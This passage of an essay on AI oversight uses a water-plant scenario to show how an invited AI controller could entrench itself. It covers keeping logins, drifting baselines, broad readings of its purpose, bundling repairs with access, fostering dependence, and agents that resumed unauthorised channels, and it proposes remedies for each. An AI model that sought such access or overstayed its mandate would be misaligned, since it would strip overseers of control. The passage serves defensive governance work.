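| How this type of dosing fault develops | Yes, if the list permits it | Ask for a written copy for its own staff |
| The plant's layout and weak points | No, but the authority may lend it back with a new invitation | Store the file where the controller can't reach it |
| Passwords and keys | No | Replace them all |
| Which operators give way under pressure | No | Change who reviews the controller's advice |

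There is more reason to make a controller forget a plant than to make a plumber forget a house after mending its pipes, because a controller could remember every valve exactly, pass copies to other systems and serve hundreds of towns at once. Forgetting still has a significant drawback, as the 51.2% in the AgentRewind experiment suggests, and a controller that has to relearn the plant may be slower in the next emergency. Lending the file back solves most of that problem.

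Whether the authority can enforce these defaults depends on where the knowledge is stored. If it is in a memory file, staff can copy the file on day 1 and require the controller's operator to restore that copy at exit. Cutting a language model's context short removes knowledge held in that text but not habits the model acquired through training, so Zhai and colleagues' assumption that this can always roll back an agent's knowledge does not hold for those habits. Removing them may mean returning to an earlier version of the model, and the authority can't easily confirm that the operator has done so. The invitation should therefore forbid training on the plant's data unless an entry allows it.

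An incident in July 2026 shows why removal matters, although nobody had asked the agents involved to intervene in anything. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July, revoked its agents' credentials and resumed work on 7 July, but the next day agents that had trained while an earlier unauthorised channel was open began communicating without permission again. The timing is consistent with a habit that survived the clean-up, but these agents may have come up with the idea themselves, as earlier agents had without any such training.

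It is safer for the authority to assume that the controller remembers everything. Staff can then make its knowledge less useful by changing whatever it refers to, such as by replacing passwords so that the plant no longer accepts the ones it remembers.

### Inspecting or rebuilding

Staff can roll back the changes they know about, but a computer that the controller used may contain others that the inspectors missed. Staff can inspect the machine again, or erase it and rebuild it from a clean copy.

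Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced this choice in the same month, after AI agents broke into its systems. This was an attack rather than an invited intervention, so it is evidence only about restoration. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It didn't rebuild everything; it checked its published software packages and declared them clean. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what had happened, which took hours instead of the usual days.

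Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* summarises a 27 July review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It reports that the agents had scattered code from a security test across the company's systems. Staff struggled to tell this code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about. They rebuilt roughly a third of the infrastructure, according to SANS, a security training organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists two of the measures that worked as the mass replacement of credentials and "immutable infrastructure", meaning machines that staff replace instead of modifying.

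These accounts show that rebuilding on this scale is feasible, at least for a company whose machines are easy to replace. They can't show that rebuilding removed everything, and Hugging Face was still assessing the damage when it published its disclosure. Hugging Face also had an unusual reason to rebuild, because so much harmless code looked dangerous, whereas at a water plant the greater risk may be that a compromised machine looks normal.

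A short calculation shows how much an inspection can achieve. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given machine hides something that keeps the controller in place. An inspection misses 20% of such cases and never raises a false alarm. If a machine passes, the chance that it still hides something is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.96 ≈ 1%

For one machine, that may be acceptable. But if 50 machines pass and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one hides something is

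1 − (1 − 0.0104)⁵⁰ ≈ 41%

A single missed case may be all the controller needs. A second inspection that also misses 20% of cases would lower the chance that something remains from 41% to about 10%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The machines may not be independent either. If the controller used the same trick on all of them, the chance that something remains is lower than 41%, but whatever remains would probably be on many machines.

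Whether to rebuild the remaining machines or only inspect them depends on the cost. At $2,000 per machine, rebuilding all 50 costs $100,000. If this removes the 41% risk completely, it is worth the money when a hidden foothold in the plant would do more than about $245,000 of damage. The damage could easily be greater for equipment that doses the water of 400,000 people. For the computer that prints staff rotas, inspection is probably enough, as long as it has no connection to the pumps.

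A rebuild works only if the clean copy dates from before the controller's arrival. At the plant, that copy contains the dosing program that failed, so staff must reinstall the approved program from files they have checked. They should save the old disks first, because erasing a machine also destroys evidence of what the controller did. They should rebuild a few machines at a time to keep the water running, and replace the passwords before reconnecting any machine, because an old login may still work on a rebuilt one. Rebuilding does not remove an authorisation at the chemical supplier or change an operator's habit of asking the controller for advice.

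### The final count

The staff begin with the six changes that kept the controller in place, because any of them could interfere with the rest of the work. They can delete or cancel five outright, including the monthly job that sends records out. The sixth is in the manual dosing instructions, where they remove the controller's edits and keep the operator's warning about the valve.

The three refused repairs need more care. Staff return the overflow pipe to its old route and pay the gardeners for their ruined vegetables. They warn businesses that may have come to rely on the higher water pressure, then lower it in stages over two weeks. Removing the uncertified tank lining would bring back the leak, so they replace it with a certified one.

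Most of the 42 incidental leftovers are simpler. Staff close the bypass valve and restore 32 other items to their recorded state. Four, including the pump hire, end by themselves within days. The other five need compensation, such as resurfacing a footpath that the controller had a contractor dig up.

| Refused changes | Rolled back | Expired | Compensated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that kept the controller in place | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
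| Refused repairs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Incidental leftovers | 33 | 4 | 5 | 42 |
| Total | 41 | 4 | 6 | 51 |

The table counts the changes but not all their effects. The monthly job had already run once, and nobody can get back the records it sent. One of the incidental leftovers, a sensor setting, overwrote a week of readings before staff corrected it. The authority lists both as losses in its register and tells the customers whose records were sent.

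Four changes exceeded their listed form, and the staff also bring these back within their limits, for instance by recalibrating a sensor. Of the controller's 180 changes, 51 are now gone and 129 remain: the 116 that matched the list, these four, and the nine repairs that the authority approved after exit.

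## How an unclear baseline lets a controller entrench itself

The water authority could identify 51 changes to remove because it had agreed beforehand what the plant should look like at exit. Without that agreement, it would have had to argue over every change with a controller that knew the plant better than anyone. The risk of entrenchment grows if the controller returns many times, because each intervention can start from whatever the last one left behind.

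An unclear baseline encourages entrenchment through both approved and illicit changes. This happens when the authority compares each result with the latest state, interprets the purpose too broadly, approves repairs and access together, comes to depend on the controller, or leaves disputed changes in force during a slow review. This list is new, but most of the mechanisms have parallels in AI research and in law.

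### Why no plan is needed

Suppose the dosing fault returns twice a year. If the controller has left, the authority needs a day to invite it back each time, so the plant loses two days of safe dosing a year. If the controller has kept a login, it fixes each fault in ten minutes. A planner that ranks its options by lost hours will keep the login, even though its goal doesn't include access or power. A clear baseline would list the login as a fault, but without one, the ranking includes no penalty for keeping it.

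This can also happen in ordinary delegation. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that whenever an AI system receives tools and authority, the quickest action may not serve the institution that assigned the task.

Water authorities' choices can have the same effect. If they invite back whichever controller gave them the least trouble, and controllers that kept access gave less trouble, most controllers in use will eventually be ones that keep access.

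Some evidence from chat assistants suggests that people can approve more of systems that weaken their control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. A preference model, which predicts the answers people like and is used to train assistants, also sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

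The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and they accept that some people may want to defer. They also studied private users, not public bodies. Still, a board that judges a controller by how pleased its members feel on day 30 relies on the same kind of short-term approval.

### Comparing with the latest state

Suppose the authority lets the controller's programs redirect 10 million litres of water a day between districts without a human decision. At each exit it tolerates a difference of up to 2%, measured from the previous exit. The controller returns for 12 interventions, and the volume rises by the full 2% each time:

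10 × 1.02¹² ≈ 12.7 million litres

The volume has grown by 27% with no recorded breach. By the second intervention it was already 4.04% above the original figure, which would have exceeded the tolerance if growth had been measured from that figure. At the same pace, the volume would double after about 35 interventions.

The warning sign is that the differences are all in the same direction. If each difference were random, between −2% and +2%, the volume would typically end within about 4% of where it started, and the chance of 12 rises in a row would be 1 in 4,096. A growing town could also cause a long run of rises, so the run doesn't prove that the controller sought them, but someone should find the cause.

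Dividing the 2% among the 12 interventions would leave about 0.17% for each, which may be too small to measure. It is better to keep the record from before the first intervention as a second point of comparison, much as the FDA's rule on older devices does, and limit the total drift. Inspectors would use the original record to find drift and the latest approved baseline to find new faults, which would be hard to spot among hundreds of legitimate changes if they compared only with the original. If the total drift passed, say, 5%, the approvers would have to see the whole history before accepting a new baseline. The authority can track its test results for the controller's reach in the same way.

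### Reading the purpose broadly

A controller invited to restore safe dosing may ask for forecasts of water demand, because the right dose depends on the flow. It may then ask for household meter readings to improve the forecasts, and for the dates when people are on holiday to make better use of the readings. Each piece of data would improve dosing slightly, so the authority can't dismiss any of the requests as irrelevant, and the same reasoning would justify continuing to collect the data after exit.

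To spot this, the authority can ask what observation would show that the purpose has been achieved. One answer would be that the outlet has stayed within its chlorine range for ten days. If nobody can name such an observation, the purpose has no end point. Another warning sign is that each new request needs a longer explanation of how it relates to dosing.

Careful drafting helps, but someone other than the controller should interpret the wording. Where it is unclear, the authority should read it as permitting the repair but not continuing access, which needs its own grant. Any interpretation the approvers accept should apply only to the change they are reviewing. Otherwise the controller can cite their approval of demand forecasts in one intervention as an argument for household data in the next.

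### Approving a repair and access together

Suppose a new dosing program is worth $100,000 a year to the authority, and the board would pay $30,000 a year to avoid the risk of giving the controller a permanent connection. If the controller offers the two as a package, accepting it leaves the authority $70,000 a year better off than refusing it. But the program without the connection would be worth the full $100,000. The package looks attractive because the board is comparing it with a broken plant, when it should be comparing it with a repaired plant without the connection.

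*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction between formal and real authority that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that proposes the options and describes their trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on everything. A board that may choose only between the package and nothing is in the same position as those managers.

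A proposal deserves suspicion if it describes the repair's benefits at length but mentions access only as a technical requirement. The authority can ask for a version without access, have an independent engineer check that version, and vote on the repair and the access separately.

Sometimes the program really can't work without the connection, for instance because it needs more computing power than the authority owns. The engineer should confirm this by testing the program with the connection off. If the approvers still want the package, they should treat the connection as one of its drawbacks and set an end date for it.

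### Becoming necessary

A controller can also become entrenched without any breach, because people lose the ability to do its work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this process on the scale of whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. If AI systems take over that work, economies and governments no longer depend on people for it, and voting and buying lose much of their force too. This could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking".

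They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can pay less attention to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. At the water plant, the board would still vote and the head of treatment would still sign. But if only the controller could predict the effects of a decision, they would have little choice but to follow its advice. Inspecting accounts and files wouldn't reveal this dependence.

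Ordinary cost-cutting can also entrench a controller. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) explains that checking a more reliable AI catches fewer errors, so the immediate return on checking falls if its cost and the consequences of errors stay the same. Suppose a check costs $5 and always catches an error that would cost $1,000. With one error in 100 decisions, each check prevents $10 in losses on average. With one in 10,000, it prevents 10 cents, and an accountant would reasonably recommend dropping it. But the operators would then lose the practice they need to spot a rare error or run the plant alone. The remaining $4.90 is therefore best treated as the price of keeping that skill, and the authority can decide whether to pay it.

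The loss of human skills can begin before the controller takes over anything. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people invest less in skills they expect AI to replace. A board that expects the controller to be available next time may not replace a retiring operator.

One sign of dependence is that staff no longer overrule the controller. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without scrutiny, and warns against keeping experts in the process merely to take the blame. But staff may also keep accepting advice because it is good, so the authority needs drills to find out whether they could still manage without the controller.

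Staff don't have to keep every skill. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as a loss of power when a person who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill matters when people need it to see the world accurately, judge what they value or act on those values. The operators could safely forget how to draw dosing charts by hand, but not how to recognise unsafe water or set a safe dose. The approvers should name the few essential skills, and drills should test them.

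Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people would notice the change, disagree about it and organise against it, so events would change direction more often than the scenario allows. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast about whole societies, particularly as Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument rather than measurements. At a water plant, though, resistance depends on being able to do without the controller, because the board can't credibly threaten to disconnect it if that would cut off the water supply.

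### Profiting from a slow review

Suppose the regulator needs 90 days to decide whether the rule that copies alarms to the controller may stay. If the rule remains in force during the review, the controller gets 90 days of alarms even if the regulator then rejects the rule. If the authority suspends the rule by default, the controller gets no alarms unless the regulator approves the rule.

The default also affects who wants the review to finish. If the rule stays in force during the review, a controller that values early warnings has no reason to hurry. If the rule is suspended, anyone who wants it back has a reason to supply good evidence quickly, but opponents can gain from delay. For example, a competing supplier could keep a useful change out of service for three months with a weak objection. The requirement for reasoned objections and a fixed decision date would limit this.

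Suspension is costly when the change deserved approval. Let p be the chance that it did, b the daily benefit of a change that deserves approval, and h the daily harm of one that doesn't. Over a review of D days, leaving the change in force costs (1 − p)hD on average, while suspending it costs pbD. Suspension is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)h > pb

A faster review reduces the expected loss under either default, but doesn't change which is better, because the length of the review cancels out. If 90% of such changes deserve approval, suspension makes sense only when a day of wrongful influence does more than nine times as much harm as a day without a useful change. A pipe seal gives the controller no influence, so it can stay during the review. Remote control of the water supply for 400,000 people could easily do enough harm to justify suspension. The formula assumes that the harm is the same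 every day, but access that can influence the reviewers may become more harmful over time, which favours suspension.

Staff can't safely stop some changes. If the controller has set up an improvised treatment process for a contaminated well, switching off that process might send untreated water to a hospital. Staff should then run the process themselves and keep the controller disconnected. The same applies to any other unlisted change that is preventing harm.

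If the process works only with the controller connected, the regulator could allow the connection for seven days at a time, so the controller would keep some influence but only with repeated permission. A 90-day review would then involve up to 13 such decisions, each based on a report of what the staff had done to end the dependence. The authority would also need another water source ready in case the regulator refused.

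### Invited forces that stay too long

Article 3(e) of the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) covers troops who are in another country with its agreement. The sending state can commit aggression by using them in breach of the agreed conditions or by keeping them there after the agreement has ended.

Article 2 lets the Security Council decide that an incident isn't serious enough to count. A similar exception would suit a controller whose login closed a minute late. Article 5 adds that no special advantage gained through aggression is lawful. The authority could likewise disregard any advantage a controller gained by overstaying. A controller that had collected data for three months without permission, for example, couldn't use its superior knowledge of the plant as a reason to stay.

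In a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice considered the limits of Congo's consent to Ugandan troops operating in the east of the country. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005*, the consent was limited to certain places and objectives rather than "open-ended", and Congo could withdraw it at any time without further formalities. Uganda later justified a much larger operation by its security interests, but the Court found that the operation's aims did not fit the legal concept of self-defence.

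The end of the consent was harder to date. On 28 July 1998, Congo's president, Laurent-Désiré Kabila, announced that he had ended the Rwandan military presence and that this marked the end of all foreign forces in the country. Uganda argued that he meant only Rwanda. The Court called the wording ambiguous and concluded that consent had ended no later than 8 August, the last day of a summit at which Congo accused Uganda of invading. A water authority can avoid this problem with a notice that names the controller, each form of access and the hour it ends.

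The Court also interpreted the 1999 Lusaka Agreement, which provided for an orderly withdrawal of foreign forces. It held that Congo had accepted a way for the troops to leave, but had not consented to their presence in the meantime. *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren* disagrees and reads this and later agreements as consent to the troops' presence on the terms they set out. Since judges can differ over this, an authority that gives a controller two weeks to wind down should state in writing what the controller may do during that time.

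Uganda's troops left in June 2003, nearly five years after the latest date on which consent could have ended. Two and a half years later, the Court ruled that Uganda owed reparation, but by then the troops had long since had their influence. With a controller, it is safer if staff can cut off its access without waiting for a ruling.

The Court also applied article 43 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which requires an army occupying foreign territory to restore public order and safety as far as possible, while respecting the country's existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". The Court found that Uganda was the occupying power in the district of Ituri, where a Ugandan general had created a new province, and that Uganda had failed in these duties.

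The same combination of duties would suit a controller. It could make the repairs that safety required, but it would have to leave its hosts' decision-making rules alone. At the plant, it could mend the dosing system, but it could not change who has to approve a new dose unless there was no other way to keep the water safe. The comparison is imperfect because an occupier rules by force and a controller is invited. Lawyers also use these rules to judge an overstay, so they aren't evidence of how likely an AI system is to attempt one.

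### What emergency powers suggest

There is also evidence from governments about how temporary powers affect institutions. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a yearly risk of 4%, for example, would rise to 7%.

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of the research, reported an increase of 59% for the same number of countries and the same period, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the details of the analysis. It also compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A leader who already wants to weaken parliament may be more likely to declare an emergency, and then the emergency isn't the only cause of the decline.

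Checking whether an emergency was lawful would not catch every problem. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identified 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Leaders may skip procedures that are too demanding, though the correlation can't prove this. If so, an automatic end date may protect a water authority better than another layer of approval.

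Temporary measures can also help bring about a permanent change. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how emergency measures in India in 2018 and 2019, followed by a constitutional change, effectively ended Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy.

These figures can't be used to predict how a controller would behave. Presidents have careers and political ambitions, but officials can refuse their orders and voters can remove them from office. A controller may have no such ambitions, but it could serve thousands of hosts at once and would never have to retire. It may also be easier to restrain, because a password can be set to expire whether or not its holder agrees. The cautious lesson is that the end of an emergency power should not depend on whoever holds it.

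### The case against a strict baseline

A strict baseline can preserve an unfair situation, and the prior state may not deserve protection just because it came first. Suppose the old pumping schedule left a poor district with weak water pressure every evening, and the controller corrected this while repairing the dosing system. If nobody had listed the correction, a strict rule would bring back the old schedule.

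Article 43 faces a similar complaint, because an occupier that respects the existing laws may have to preserve oppressive ones. Since the Cold War, states have mostly carried out major post-conflict reforms collectively, often through the UN Security Council. This allows reforms to go ahead without letting the occupier alone decide which ones are good.

Strict rules can also undo a real repair if the approvers forget to list a calibration it depends on. Staff could likewise lose a better shift handover procedure if the list covered only equipment.

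The cost of a strict exit may deter people from inviting help. If inspections and reviews cost $200,000, an authority will put up with any problem it expects to cost less than that, and some of those problems will get worse. The authority may even keep the controller permanently to avoid paying for another exit, in which case the strict rule would have caused the entrenchment it was meant to prevent. Some people made a related argument against the UN definition of aggression. According to the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, a history of the resolution on its legal website, they feared that a definition would restrict the organisation's flexibility and so make peace harder to achieve.

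These objections are convincing against a rule that automatically restores the prior state, but, as the table shows, they are much weaker against remedies that limit only the controller's influence.

| Remedy | What it may cost | Does it survive the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the original baseline and limiting total drift | Some extra inspection | Yes, because recording a change doesn't undo it |
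| Voting on repairs and access separately | Time to prepare a version without access | Yes, because the repair can stay |
| Suspending the controller's access during a review | Some useful services may stop | Yes, with an exception where stopping would endanger people |
| Practising essential skills | Staff time | Yes, if the list of skills is short |
| Reading the purpose narrowly | Useful work may have to wait | Partly, if the approvers can answer requests quickly |
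| Removing every unlisted change automatically | Real cures may disappear | Only for the controller's access; someone should assess other changes first |

The authority can also scale the exit procedure to the risk. A one-day repair may need only a short check if the controller receives no passwords and nothing stays connected to it afterward. A month in control of the pumps justifies the full procedure.

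Under the surviving remedies, the fairer pumping schedule could stay in force while the regulator hears from both districts, because the schedule gives the controller no influence. The controller's ability to adjust it would still end on day 30.
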